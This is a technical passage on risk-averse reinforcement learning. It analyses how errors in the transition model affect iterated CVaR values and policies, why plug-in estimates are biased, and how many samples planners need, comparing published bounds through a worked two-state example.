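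### When a small τ amplifies the error

CVaR can multiply the sensitivity to model error by at most 1/τ, and often the increase is smaller. The derivation bounded (c − V)₊ by span(V), but the optimal cutoff c is the τ-quantile, so span(V) can be replaced by the distance from the lowest value to the quantile (the higher quantile, if the kernels differ). If the next values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the τ-quantile is 10τ. Dividing by τ gives 10, which is the span, so CVaR is no more sensitive than the mean. Errors that only move probability among next states above the quantile have no effect.

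The full factor applies when a bad outcome with probability below τ lies far below everything else, because the quantile is then among the ordinary outcomes, far above the bad one. If the bad outcome has probability at least τ under both kernels, it makes up the whole tail and the error is zero. For the estimate of 0.08, the error in the value of risky is 0.15 at τ = 1, 0.46 at τ = 0.2 and 0.55 at τ = 0.1, but zero at τ = 0.08 and below. So CVaR is most sensitive to a wrong probability when τ is close to that probability.

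Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give one-step bounds that the planner can evaluate without knowing P. Suppose that the distribution functions of the next value under P̂ and P differ by at most ε everywhere, which is true whenever the TV distance is at most ε. In terms of rewards, for ε < τ the true CVaR is at least

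(ε/τ) × min V + (1 − ε/τ) × CVaR_{τ−ε} under P̂.

The first term allows for the error hiding the worst outcome in a share ε/τ of the tail. With an estimated probability of 0.08 for B and ε = 0.02, the bound gives B a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08/0.18 = 0.5, equal to its weight under the true kernel. Once ε reaches τ, the bound falls to min V, and the model no longer limits how bad the tail can be.

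These results depend on bounded rewards. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) study unbounded losses with only a finite moment of order 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1, in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*. The change in CVaR can then grow like TV^(λ/(1+λ))/τ, and they prove that no bound with a better exponent is possible. At λ = 1 the bound scales with the square root of TV, so cutting the model's error a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold. The bound shrinks this slowly because a tiny probability can fall on an enormous loss.

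### The loss from acting on the wrong model

A wrong value does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision. Let π⋆ be the best policy under P and π̂ the best under P̂, and write V^π and V̂^π for the value of a policy π under the two kernels. The loss from following π̂ is

V^π⋆ − V^π̂ = (V^π⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle term is never positive, because π̂ is optimal under P̂. So the loss is at most the model's underestimate of the best policy's value plus its overestimate of the chosen policy's value. Each of these errors is at most γ × TV/(τ(1 − γ)) times the span of that policy's value function, so the loss is at most about twice the error in the values. Stopping value iteration early adds another term, which shrinks with more iterations.

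With the estimate of 0.05, risky is worth 8.16 under the model and safe is worth 8, so the planner chooses risky and gets 6.90, a loss of 1.10. The first term of this loss is 0 because the model's value for safe is correct. The second is 8 − 8.16 = −0.16, and the third is 8.16 − 6.90 = 1.27 (the figures are rounded). With the estimate of 0.08, the model's value for risky is also wrong, but the planner still chooses safe and loses nothing.

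The two actions tie when the model's probability of B is 1/18, about 0.056. As the estimate falls below that point, the model's optimal value rises continuously from 8 to slightly more than 8. But the planner switches from the safe action to the risky one, and the value it actually gets drops from 8 to 6.90.

This jump is consistent with the bound on the loss. The drop is large because the true probability, 0.1, is far from 1/18. If the true probability were close to 1/18, a small error could still flip the policy, but the two actions would be worth almost the same. A small error in the kernel can therefore change the policy completely, but it can cause only a small loss.

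A single observation can cause such a flip. With ten trials of risky, the planner plays risky if none reaches B and safe if one does. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that this fragility can persist in large samples when losses are heavy-tailed. They construct two options, one with strictly lower CVaR, and show that adding or removing one observation in a sample of n reverses the estimated ranking with a probability that falls no faster than polynomially in n, up to logarithmic factors.

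They trace much of the instability to the cutoff c, which can jump even though CVaR itself changes smoothly. In the example at τ = 0.2, the quantile is V(A) while the probability of B is below 0.2 and drops to V(B) when that probability reaches 0.2. They also claim in their theorem that such jumps occur for distributions whose quantile is unique but has little probability around it. This part is wrong, because arbitrarily small changes can move a unique quantile quickly but cannot make it jump. A jump requires an interval that contains no probability, and in a finite MDP there is one between any two neighbouring next-state values.

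### Continuous states and smoother distances

TV distance does not depend on how far the model misplaces probability. If a robot moves to position 0.500 and the model predicts 0.501, the TV distance is 1 and the TV bound is useless, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance (V is L-Lipschitz), then so does (c − V)₊, and the one-step error is at most L/τ times the Wasserstein distance.

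CVaR can attain this factor too. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) gives the largest change in CVaR within a Wasserstein distance d as exactly d/τ, which an adversary attains by moving each of the worst τ fraction of outcomes by d/τ. Mulumudi and colleagues give a constant of 1/(1 − α) for their corresponding result. This is correct only if α is the confidence level, but elsewhere in their paper α is the tail fraction, which we call τ.

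However, V need not be Lipschitz, even if the rewards and transitions are. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with one action and states between 0 and 1. State x moves to 2x, or to 1 if 2x exceeds 1. With γ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the reward is 0 for x up to 1/2 and √x − 1/√2 above that, and the value function is V(x) = √x. Moving the start from 0 to 0.0001 raises the value by 0.01, a hundred times the distance. This happens because each step doubles the distance between two nearby states below 1/2, and discounting by 0.71 is too weak to offset the doubling.

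Replacing the mean with CVaR changes nothing in this example, because every transition is certain and so the density-ratio set contains only the nominal distribution. Wang and Blanchet make the same point about KL sets. They prove that, under mild conditions, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius makes the value function Lipschitz again, but their bound on its slope grows like 1/radius as the ball shrinks.

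Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, give general conditions for iterated coherent risk measures, which include iterated CVaR. They let one parameter θ determine the costs, the kernel, the allowed actions, the discount factor and the planner's attitude to risk, and they ask when the optimal value varies continuously with the state and θ. Their first theorem requires that

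- costs are bounded and vary continuously with the state, action and θ, and so do the allowed actions (with the state and θ) and the discount factor (with θ), which must stay below a limit less than 1;
- the probability of every set of next states varies continuously, and the kernel has a density with respect to one common measure;
- the risk envelope, the set of altered probabilities, varies continuously too.

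A second theorem covers models in which raising the state raises costs and next states and adds no actions. For these models, the costs, kernel and allowed actions need only be continuous in the state and action for each fixed θ, and in the action and θ for each fixed state.

Shao and colleagues check the continuity of CVaR itself only for outcomes with continuous distribution functions. Their check does not apply to a finite MDP, where the next state's value has a discrete distribution. The one-step TV bound does apply, because its proof allows atoms, and it implies that the fixed point is continuous in the kernel for every τ > 0.

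They also conclude that the optimal policy is "lower semi-continuous", citing Berge's maximum theorem. That theorem normally gives upper hemicontinuity of the set of optimal actions. A limit of optimal actions is still optimal, but an action can drop out of the set after an arbitrarily small change. In the two-state example, both actions are optimal at the tie, but only one is optimal on either side of it. Continuity of the value therefore does not guarantee that policies computed from slightly different models are similar.

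Their third theorem gives a rate. Let L_c be the Lipschitz constant of the costs, L_D that of the set of allowed actions, and L_ρ that of the set of worst-case distributions, measured in Wasserstein distance. If γ(1 + L_ρ)(1 + L_D) < 1, the optimal value is Lipschitz in the state and θ with constant

L_c(1 + L_D) / (1 − γ(1 + L_ρ)(1 + L_D)).

The condition is demanding, and the two-state example fails it. Suppose that A and B are one unit apart. The adversary can make the risky action lead from A to B with any probability up to 0.5, while B always returns to A, so the two sets are 0.5 apart and L_ρ is at least 0.5. The theorem then requires γ below 2/3, but the example has γ = 0.9. For the ordinary mean the corresponding figure is only 0.1, so risk aversion makes the condition harder to meet. The TV bound needs no such condition and is more useful for finite models. Similar risk-neutral bounds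 have the same form. For example, *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) also multiplies a distance between kernels by a matching measure of how much the value function varies.

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values*, ask a related question about an ordinary expected return. Their planner takes the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P̂, and they measure how far the resulting value lies below the true optimum. Assume that the reward is L_r-Lipschitz, the true kernel lies inside the ball, and the true kernel is L_P-Lipschitz with L_P < 1/γ. (If the state space is unbounded, they add some growth conditions.) Then the robust value never exceeds the true optimal value, and the gap is at most

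2 L_r ε (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)).

Writing this as a double sum and simplifying gives the expression above. The bound is linear in the radius ε and does not depend on the number of dimensions. The factor of 2 appears because the true kernel may lie ε from the ball's centre in one direction and the adversary's choice ε away in the other. It drops out if the ball is centred on the true kernel.

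Neufeld and Sester illustrate the bound with a player who repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets on whether the next number of heads will be higher or lower than the last. The tosses do not depend on the state, so L_P = 0. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.45, the gap is at most about 2.6ε if the centre is the true model.

A similar bound holds for CVaR, with 1 − τ in place of the radius. Every Q in the CVaR set satisfies P = τQ + (1 − τ)R for some distribution R, so the TV distance between Q and P is at most 1 − τ. (Deng and colleagues state the looser limit (1 − τ)/τ.) Applying the perturbation inequality to the CVaR and ordinary operators then shows that iterated CVaR values lie below the ordinary ones by at most γ(1 − τ) span(V)/(1 − γ), where V is the ordinary value function.

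### A bad state that the model leaves out

Suppose P̂ gives B a probability of zero. The model then values risky at 10 for every τ. At τ = 0.2 the true value is 6.90, so the error is 3.10, which equals the upper bound. Under P̂ the process never leaves A, so the model makes the same error at every step, which is the assumption behind the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The perturbation bound covers this case, but the lower bound on the true mean fails. If the CVaR set around P̂ contains the true kernel, the estimated iterated CVaR is at most the true mean, 9.17. The estimate of 0.02 in the table only just meets this condition and gives exactly 9.17. An estimate of zero does not meet it, and the planner then computes a value of 10, higher than a risk-neutral planner would compute with the right model.

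Lowering τ makes this worse. At τ = 0.1, the true iterated CVaR of risky falls to 5.26 because the adversary sends the process to B every time, but the model still gives 10. The error grows to 4.74, and the loss from playing risky instead of safe grows from 1.10 to 2.74.

In the extreme case, which Deng and colleagues call worst-path reinforcement learning, τ is at most p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. CVaR is then the lowest value among the possible next states, so it depends on which transitions are possible and not on how likely they are. Errors in the positive probabilities do not change it as long as the estimates stay at or above τ, so the planner only has to find every possible next state.

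The opposite mistake, giving an impossible disaster a positive probability, does harm for the same reason. A probability of 0.02 counts as 0.1 at τ = 0.2 and as a certainty at τ = 0.02. At τ = 0.2 a probability of one in a billion makes almost no difference. But for a planner who takes the worst case over all possible next states, raising a probability from zero to one in a billion can change the value a lot, so the value is not a continuous function of the kernel.

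### Why a plug-in estimate is biased

A plug-in estimate of CVaR, which treats P̂ as the true kernel, is biased upward even when P̂ is unbiased. For fixed next-state values V, CVaR is a convex function of the kernel, so by Jensen's inequality its average over random estimates P̂ is at least its value at the true kernel. The bias arises because the planner chooses the cutoff that is best under P̂ rather than under the true kernel.

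In ten trials of risky, the chance of no trips to B is 35%, of one trip 39%, and of two or more 26%. At τ = 0.2, the altered probabilities in these three cases are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.46 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because the altered probability cannot rise above 1, so a sample with many trips to B cannot offset one with none.

Finance researchers see the same bias in practice. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) reports that plug-in estimates typically understate risk, more so when samples are small or tails are heavy. A common remedy is to measure the bias on resampled data and correct for it. According to *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024), the corrected estimates still tend to understate risk in finite samples because resampling cannot produce extreme outcomes that the data lack,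 which is another case of missed support.

Over many steps, the direction of the bias is no longer certain. CVaR is convex in the probabilities but concave in the next-state values, so random errors in those values push the estimate down. Suppose two next states are equally likely and both are worth 5, but the planner independently estimates each as 4 or 6 with equal probability. At τ = 0.5, the estimated CVaR is the lower of the two estimates, which averages 4.5 rather than the true 5.

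Repeated visits to the same state also matter, because one estimated row then affects the value several times. In the two-state example, this adds to the upward bias. Depending on which of the three possible results the ten trials produce, the estimated value of always playing risky is 10, 6.90 or 5.26. The estimate averages 7.55, while the true value is 6.90.

In a different example, the estimated value is too low on average. State W gives no reward. The process stays in W with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to a state that gives reward 1 at every step and has value 10. At τ = 0.2 the adversary raises the probability of staying to 0.5, so W has value 8.18. With ten observed transitions out of W, the estimated value is 9 if the process never stays and 8.18 if it stays once. If it stays twice or more, the adversary can keep it in W for ever, and the estimated value is 0. The average estimate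 is 6.31, well below the true 8.18, although the one-step CVaR estimated from the same transitions with the correct values is still too high on average.

The two examples differ in whether returning to the uncertain state is good or bad, since a return to A brings another reward and a return to W only delays one. For ordinary means, the leading term of the bias in a state's value has the sign of the covariance between the value of a next state and how often the process returns from it. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an approximation by Mannor and colleagues (2007) for estimating such a bias from the data. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (2009) attributes the bias to the Bellman equation, which ties the value estimates of different states together. An unbiased estimate of the kernel does not remove the bias, as *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline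 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes.

Planning favours actions that the model overvalues, which adds a further upward bias. After ten trials of risky, the planner plays risky if B never occurred and safe otherwise. The model's optimal value is then 10 in 35% of cases and 8 in the rest, or 8.70 on average. The true value of the planner's policy is 6.90 in those 35% of cases and 8 in the rest, or 7.62 on average. The best policy achieves 8, so on average the model's optimal value is 0.70 too high and the planner's policy falls 0.38 short of the best one.

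## How many samples an estimated model needs

A planner that estimates the kernel from data can reduce its error by collecting more samples. The simplest way to study how many it needs is to assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any requested state and action. Chen and colleagues contrast this with online learning, where the planner can observe a state only after reaching it, and with offline learning from a fixed data set. With a simulator, the planner never has to explore, so it needs samples only for estimation.

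Deng and colleagues study the simplest procedure, which they call ICVaR-VI:

1. Request N next states for each of the SA pairs of state and action.
2. Set P̂(s′ | s, a) to the share of the N samples that landed in s′.
3. Run value iteration with the CVaR operator on P̂ and return the greedy policy.

The sample complexity is the total number of samples, NSA, needed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy's iterated CVaR is within ε of the best in every state.

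### The two-state example with N samples

Suppose the planner is given the value of safe, which is 8, and must estimate the value of risky from N samples, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.2. It wrongly picks risky whenever the observed frequency of B is below 1/18, about 0.056. The true probability of B is 0.1, and each mistake lowers the value by 1.10.

| Samples N | Trips to B that still lead to risky | Probability of picking risky | Average loss |
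|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 20 | at most 1 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 50 | at most 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 | at most 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 200 | at most 11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Adding samples can temporarily raise the probability of a mistake. With 17 samples, a single transition to B gives an estimated frequency of 0.059, which is high enough for the planner to choose the safe action, so it errs only 17% of the time. With 19 samples, a single transition gives 0.053, which is too low, and the planner errs 42% of the time. For large N, the probability of a mistake halves with roughly every 54 additional samples.

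A risk-neutral planner errs less often here, only about 1% of the time with 20 samples. It prefers the risky action unless the observed frequency exceeds 0.278, which is much farther from the true probability of 0.1.

As N grows, the error in the estimated value falls much more slowly than the probability of a wrong choice. For large N, the estimated iterated CVaR of always playing risky has a standard deviation of about 6.4/√N, compared with 2.3/√N for the estimated mean. Estimating the iterated CVaR as accurately as the mean therefore takes about eight times as many samples, a factor between 1/τ = 5 and 1/τ² = 25. Much of the theory concerns whether the number of samples needed in the worst case scales with 1/τ or 1/τ².

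### The upper bound

As with any wrong kernel, the loss is at most the model's error in evaluating the best policy, plus its error in evaluating the returned policy, plus a term for stopping value iteration early. Deng and colleagues bound the two model errors with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent bounded samples is likely to be from its expected value.

Fix a value function V and a cutoff c. Each sampled next state contributes a number (c − V(s′))₊ between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With high probability the average of these numbers is within a multiple of 1/((1 − γ)√N) of its true mean. CVaR uses the best cutoff, however, and that depends on the samples, so the bound has to hold for every cutoff at once. Moving c by a small amount changes the error by at most that amount. It is therefore enough to check a grid of about 3N cutoffs, which only enlarges a logarithm.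 Dividing by τ and adding up the error over the effective horizon bounds the loss by

6 √(2 log(6SAN/δ)) / (τ(1 − γ)²√N).

Setting this equal to ε gives a total of about

SA / (τ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, up to constants and logarithms, which the other bounds below also leave out.

Such bounds cover the worst MDP, so they can far exceed the number of samples a particular MDP needs. For the two-state example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 470 million samples of each state-action pair, but the table shows that 200 are more than enough. The bound allows for next-state values that differ by 10, whereas the values of A and B differ by less than 1.

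The proof has a gap, because Deng and colleagues prove their concentration lemma for a fixed policy and then apply it to the learned one. Hoeffding's inequality requires V to be independent of the samples, but the learned policy, and so its value function, depends on them. Proving the lemma for all A^S deterministic policies at once would fix this, but would require about S times as many samples.

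Another repair needs fewer samples and keeps the bound intact. To check the samples drawn in a state s, we hold V(s) at some number w and solve the rest of the estimated model. The solution does not depend on those samples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. When w equals the estimated optimal value of s, the solution is the estimated optimal value function. Using a grid of values for w again adds only to the logarithm. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang used this method in 2020 for risk-neutral problems, and it also works here because the CVaR operator has the same monotonicity and contraction properties.

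Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analyse the same kind of plug-in method for a whole family of risk measures:

ρ(Z) = sup over c of { c + E[u(Z − c)] },

where u is a concave utility function with u(0) = 0. CVaR corresponds to a utility that multiplies shortfalls by 1/τ and ignores gains. Their bounds grow with the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the utility of the largest possible shortfall. For CVaR this gives SA/(τ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate the optimal values, but SA/(τ²(1 − γ)⁶ε²) to find a good policy. The second figure is what the first becomes when one replaces ε by ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the accuracy in the values that guarantees a loss of at most ε for the greedy policy. That general conversion is safe but costs two extra powers of the horizon, which the grid over w avoids.

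### Why the variance saves a factor only for τ near 1

Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that the ordinary mean needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, fewer by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The improvement comes from Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the samples in place of their range. The variance of a policy's value cannot be large at every step, because the discounted variances of the single steps add up to the variance of the total reward. The errors accumulated over a run are then of order 1/((1 − γ)^1.5 √N) instead of 1/((1 − γ)²√N).

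With CVaR this accounting breaks down. The samples come from the nominal kernel, so the nominal variance determines the noise in each step. The errors, though, accumulate along the process that the adversary has altered, and the variances add up properly only when both refer to the same kernel. Deng and colleagues bound the difference between the two variances by 6(1 − τ)/(τ(1 − γ)²). Their argument then leads to a number of samples per state and action of order

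[ 1/(τ²(1 − γ)³) + (1 − τ)/(τ³(1 − γ)⁴) ] / ε².

When τ ≥ γ, the factor 1 − τ is at most 1 − γ and cancels one power of the horizon in the second term. The total falls to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as for the mean. When τ is smaller, the second term dominates, and using the variance gives no better dependence on the horizon than Hoeffding's inequality did. At γ = 0.9, the improved bound applies only if the planner ignores at most the best tenth of outcomes, and the range of τ it covers shrinks as γ approaches 1.

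### Two models that are hard to tell apart

Deng and colleagues show that the extra power of the horizon is necessary. They construct two models that call for different actions but are so similar that a planner needs many samples to tell them apart.

State 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is 10 at γ = 0.9. State 0 gives no reward. One action there leads to state 1 with probability 0.81 and the other with probability 0.80, and both otherwise stay in state 0. The second model swaps these two probabilities. The choice of action hardly matters to a risk-neutral planner, because the value of state 0 is 8.79 with the better action and 8.78 with the worse.

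At τ = 0.2 the adversary multiplies the probability of staying by 5. Under the better action, that probability rises from 0.19 to 0.95, so the process still escapes with probability 0.05 and state 0 has value 3.10. Under the worse action, it rises from 0.20 to 1, so the process never escapes and state 0 has value 0. A difference of 0.01 in the kernel therefore changes the value by 3.10. Identifying the better action correctly 95% of the time takes about 8,500 samples of each action.

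In an ordinary MDP, a small change in an escape probability matters most when escape is rare, with a probability near 1 − γ. The variance of each sample is then only about 1 − γ, which makes the probability easier to estimate and reduces the number of samples needed by one factor of the horizon. With a CVaR objective, the adversary makes escape rare, but the simulator still samples from the nominal kernel, where escape has a probability near 1 − τ and a variance of about τ(1 − τ).

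Any method that reliably finds a policy within ε of the best must in effect identify the better action, so it cannot need fewer samples than the best statistical test between the two models. This gives the lower bound

(1 − γτ)SA / (τ(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

At τ = 1, the numerator cancels one power of the horizon, which gives the rate for the mean. For a fixed τ below 1, the lower and upper bounds have the same powers of S, A, ε and the horizon.

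The construction justifies the factor SA only for a planner who samples every state-action pair equally. The only hard choice is in one state, between two actions, so a planner who can choose which pairs to sample would take all its samples there. The standard remedy is a construction with a hard choice among many actions in each of many states.

### The gap at small τ

The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of 1/(τ(1 − γτ)). This factor is about 6 in the running example but grows without limit as τ shrinks. Deng and colleagues point out that for τ ≤ 1 − γ, the factor is at least as large as the effective horizon.

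Mortensen and Talebi address this gap with a new lower bound. They state that the correct dependence on τ is 1/τ², but their bound depends more weakly on the horizon. If 1/τ² is correct, the upper bound has the right dependence on τ, and the earlier lower bound is too low for very small τ.

A variance calculation points the other way. Let c be the τ-quantile of V. The quantity (c − V)₊ differs from zero only on outcomes below c, which have total probability at most τ, and it never exceeds span(V). Its variance is therefore at most τ × span(V)², and its average over N samples has a standard error of at most span(V) × √(τ/N). Dividing by τ leaves an error in CVaR of about

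span(V) / √(τN),

whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave span(V)/(τ√N). The best cutoff under P̂ is not exactly c, but once N exceeds a multiple of log(1/δ)/τ it lies below the 2τ-quantile with high probability, which changes only the constant.

Applying this to V⋆, which does not depend on the samples, and summing over the horizon shows that SA/(τ(1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice to estimate the optimal values. With the grid over w, the same number suffices to find a good policy. This matches the lower bound of Deng and colleagues for every τ that is not close to 1. Because the sufficient number grows only as 1/τ when γ and ε are fixed, the required number cannot grow as 1/τ² as τ shrinks. Deng and colleagues introduce the extra factor of 1/τ in their Bernstein argument when they replace the variance of the truncated value min(V, c) with the variance of V.

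### When τ is below every transition probability

All these bounds grow without limit as τ approaches 0, yet the problem becomes easy once τ is at most p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. In this worst-path case, the planner only has to see each possible next state once. The hard pair of models falls outside this case because its probability of staying in state 0 is just below τ, which makes p_min smaller than τ.

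A given next state fails to appear in N samples with probability at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is less than exp(−N p_min). Each state and action has at most 1/p_min possible next states. So

N = log(SA/(p_min δ)) / p_min

samples of each pair are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ, and the total is about SA/p_min. Neither ε nor γ appears. Once the planner has seen every possible next state, it has the exact operator, not an approximation.

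In the two-state example this applies at τ ≤ 0.1. The probability of never sampling B is 0.12 after 20 samples and 0.005 after 50. One sample of B is enough to value risky correctly at 5.26, but only if the planner takes the minimum over the observed states, as Deng and colleagues do. Plugging P̂ into CVaR at τ = 0.1 would still give the wrong value when the observed frequency of B is below 0.1. Taking the minimum therefore requires knowing in advance that τ is at most p_min.

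Their matching lower bound uses a safe action and one that leads to a bad state with probability p_min, which no one can tell apart until the bad state turns up. (The printed kernel has p_min and 1 − p_min the wrong way round, and the proof works once they are swapped.)

A planner who does not know p_min can never be sure of having sampled enough. More generally, Mortensen and Talebi prove that if the utility u equals minus infinity anywhere, no finite number of samples is enough for all MDPs of a given size. This result applies to the worst-case objective, whose utility is 0 for gains and minus infinity for any shortfall, but not to CVaR with τ > 0, because CVaR's penalty for a shortfall is always finite.

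### Other objectives and other ambiguity sets

The entropic risk measure shows how much the penalty for shortfalls affects the number of samples needed. Its utility is u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, so the largest possible shortfall has a penalty of about exp(β/(1 − γ))/β. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* proves that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, at least for β above (1 − γ) log 3. Its upper bound grows like exp(2β/(1 − γ)), the square of the rate in its lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) removes the 2 from the exponent, which leaves only a polynomial gap between the bounds.

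A calculation like the one for CVaR shows why such a saving is possible. The measure depends on the mean of X = exp(−βV), which lies between exp(−β/(1 − γ)) and 1. Since X is at most 1, its variance is at most its mean. The relative error of the sample average is then at most 1/√(N × mean of X), so N needs to grow only like exp(β/(1 − γ)). With β = 2.4, the value that raised the probability of B to 0.5 in the running example, and γ = 0.9, this factor is still about 26 billion. The factor stays moderate only if the planner lowers β as the horizon grows.

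For static CVaR over T steps without discounting, Chávez and Li prove a general bound of SA T⁴L²/ε², where L measures how steeply the objective changes with the total reward. For CVaR, L is 1/τ, which gives SA T⁴/(τ²ε²). One of the four powers of T is there because their kernel may change from step to step, so the planner has T times as many rows to learn. The extra state variable, the reward collected so far, requires no extra samples, because the planner can compute it and reuse the same sampled transitions for all its values. The power of τ may be improvable here too, since Deng and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret by Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) that corresponds to a factor of only 1/τ in samples.

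Robust MDPs start from a ball of radius r around the nominal kernel instead of a risk measure. Shi and colleagues (2023) settled the case of a TV ball and showed that a robust planner can need fewer samples than a risk-neutral one. A TV adversary can always send the process to the worst state with probability r, so no state can be worth more than 1/r above the worst, and this small span limits the effect of estimation errors. The CVaR adversary cannot do this, and in the hard example it keeps the process in state 0 instead. Shi and colleagues also found that a larger radius makes learning harder for sets defined by the χ² divergence, the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P.

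Sample bounds for KL balls have taken longer to develop. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) improves the best earlier upper bound, SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²), by a factor of at least the smaller of 1/p_min and 1/(1 − γ) for radii below 1. It also gives the first lower bounds that cover every radius. The bounds depend on the smallest transition probability, p_min, because a KL ball sets no fixed limit on the density ratio, so the adversary can magnify a rare transition far more than a fairly common one. Once the radius r reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can choose any possible next state with certainty, and SA/p_min samples suffice. In terms of the equivalent EVaR level τ = exp(−r), this condition is τ ≤ p_min, the same threshold as for CVaR.

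In the table, H stands for 1/(1 − γ) and p for p_min. The worst-path entries are multiples of SA, and all other entries are multiples of SA/ε².

| Objective | Samples that suffice | Samples that are necessary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | H³ | H³ | Azar and colleagues |
| Iterated CVaR | H⁴/τ², or H³ if τ ≥ γ | (1 − γτ)H⁴/τ | Deng and colleagues |
| Worst path (τ ≤ p) | 1/p | 1/p | Deng and colleagues |
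| Static CVaR, T steps | T⁴/τ² | no matching bound | Chávez and Li |
| Recursive entropic risk | min(S, H²) H² exp(βH)/β² | exp(βH)/β² | Bahrami and colleagues |
| TV ball | H² min(1/r, H) | H² min(1/r, H) | Shi and colleagues |
| χ² ball | H³(1 + H max(r, √r)) | H³(1 + Hr) | Shi and colleagues |
| KL ball, r < 1 | H³(1 + min(exp(r/p), √r/p, 1/p) + H√r) | H³ max(1, H r exp(r), r²/(Hp)) for r ≥ 1/H | Wang and colleagues |

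The variance calculation above lowers the entry H⁴/τ² for iterated CVaR to H⁴/τ.

The rows measure accuracy in different objectives, so a smaller entry does not mean a criterion is better. Among the risk-averse criteria, iterated CVaR needs fairly few samples because its limit on the density ratio caps the weight of any single error, regardless of the value at stake or how rare the transition is.

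### Error rates in experiments

Every bound with a factor 1/ε² implies that the error falls like 1/√N, so four times as many samples halve it. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) test this rate in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* for average rewards with KL, χ², TV and Wasserstein sets, but not with CVaR. Their method solves a discounted problem on the estimated kernel, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/√n for n samples per state and action. It then multiplies the value by 1/√n to estimate the average reward per step.

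Their main test uses three states and two actions, with 30 trials at each of 20 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. They fit a line to the logarithm of the error for n ≥ 1,000, where the predicted slope is −0.5. The fitted slopes range from −0.503 to −0.464 across the four sets, two kinds of rectangularity and three versions of the kernel. On a larger model with 20 states and 30 actions, they range from −0.527 to −0.490.

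The match is less informative than it looks, because replacing the average reward with a discounted one already causes an error of order 1/√n. In the small model, the two rewarding states have deterministic transitions, which KL and χ² adversaries cannot alter, so the average reward is 1 whatever the samples show. State 0 gives no reward until the process leaves it, so the method's estimate for that state is too low by about 1/√n times the expected number of steps spent there. Sampling noise changes this error only slightly. With the KL and χ² sets, the small experiment therefore measures almost only the effect of discounting, and the slope would be close to −0.5 even with a known kernel. The TV and Wasserstein results are a better test, because those adversaries can send the process back to state 0, and the average reward then depends on the estimated probability of leaving it.

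### Learning without a simulator

A planner who has to explore pays far more for iterated CVaR. Du, Wang and Huang studied this setting in 2022, with episodes of fixed length. After converting their results from regret, the total reward lost while learning, Deng and colleagues give a lower bound of

A / (τ^(H−1) ε²),

where H again stands for the horizon, and an upper bound that is exponential in H as well.

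A planner that learns by running episodes gets its data from the nominal process, but it needs accurate estimates wherever the worst-case process goes. Suppose nine moves in a row, each with probability 0.2, lead to a state with a difficult choice. At τ = 0.2 the adversary makes each of these moves certain, so the choice in that state can decide the value at the start. In the nominal process, the planner reaches that state about once in two million (5⁹) episodes. With a simulator, it can sample there directly, and the number of samples it needs grows with the fourth power of the horizon instead of exponentially.

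The same exponential appears in work on models too large for a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) describes each state and action by d known features and assumes that the risk of the next step is a mixture of d unknown coherent risk measures, weighted by those features. The planner then learns d numbers per step instead of one for every state and action. If the risk measures are plain averages, this reduces to the linear MDP, a standard model in the risk-neutral theory.

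They also replace CVaR with a mini-batch measure that is easier to estimate. It is the expected value of the worst of n sampled next states, where n is small. For a fixed value function, the worst of n observed values is an unbiased estimate of this measure, whereas a plug-in estimate of CVaR is biased. The worst of n draws is a given next state with probability at most n times its nominal probability, so the measure satisfies the same limit on the density ratio as CVaR at τ = 1/n and is never more severe. For the risky action, the worst of five draws is B with probability 0.41, compared with 0.5 under CVaR at τ = 0.2.

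CVaR itself also allows unbiased estimates if the planner treats the cutoff c as part of the action. For a fixed c, the quantity to estimate is the ordinary average of c − (c − V)₊/τ, so one sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate. The planner then has to search over c as well as actions.

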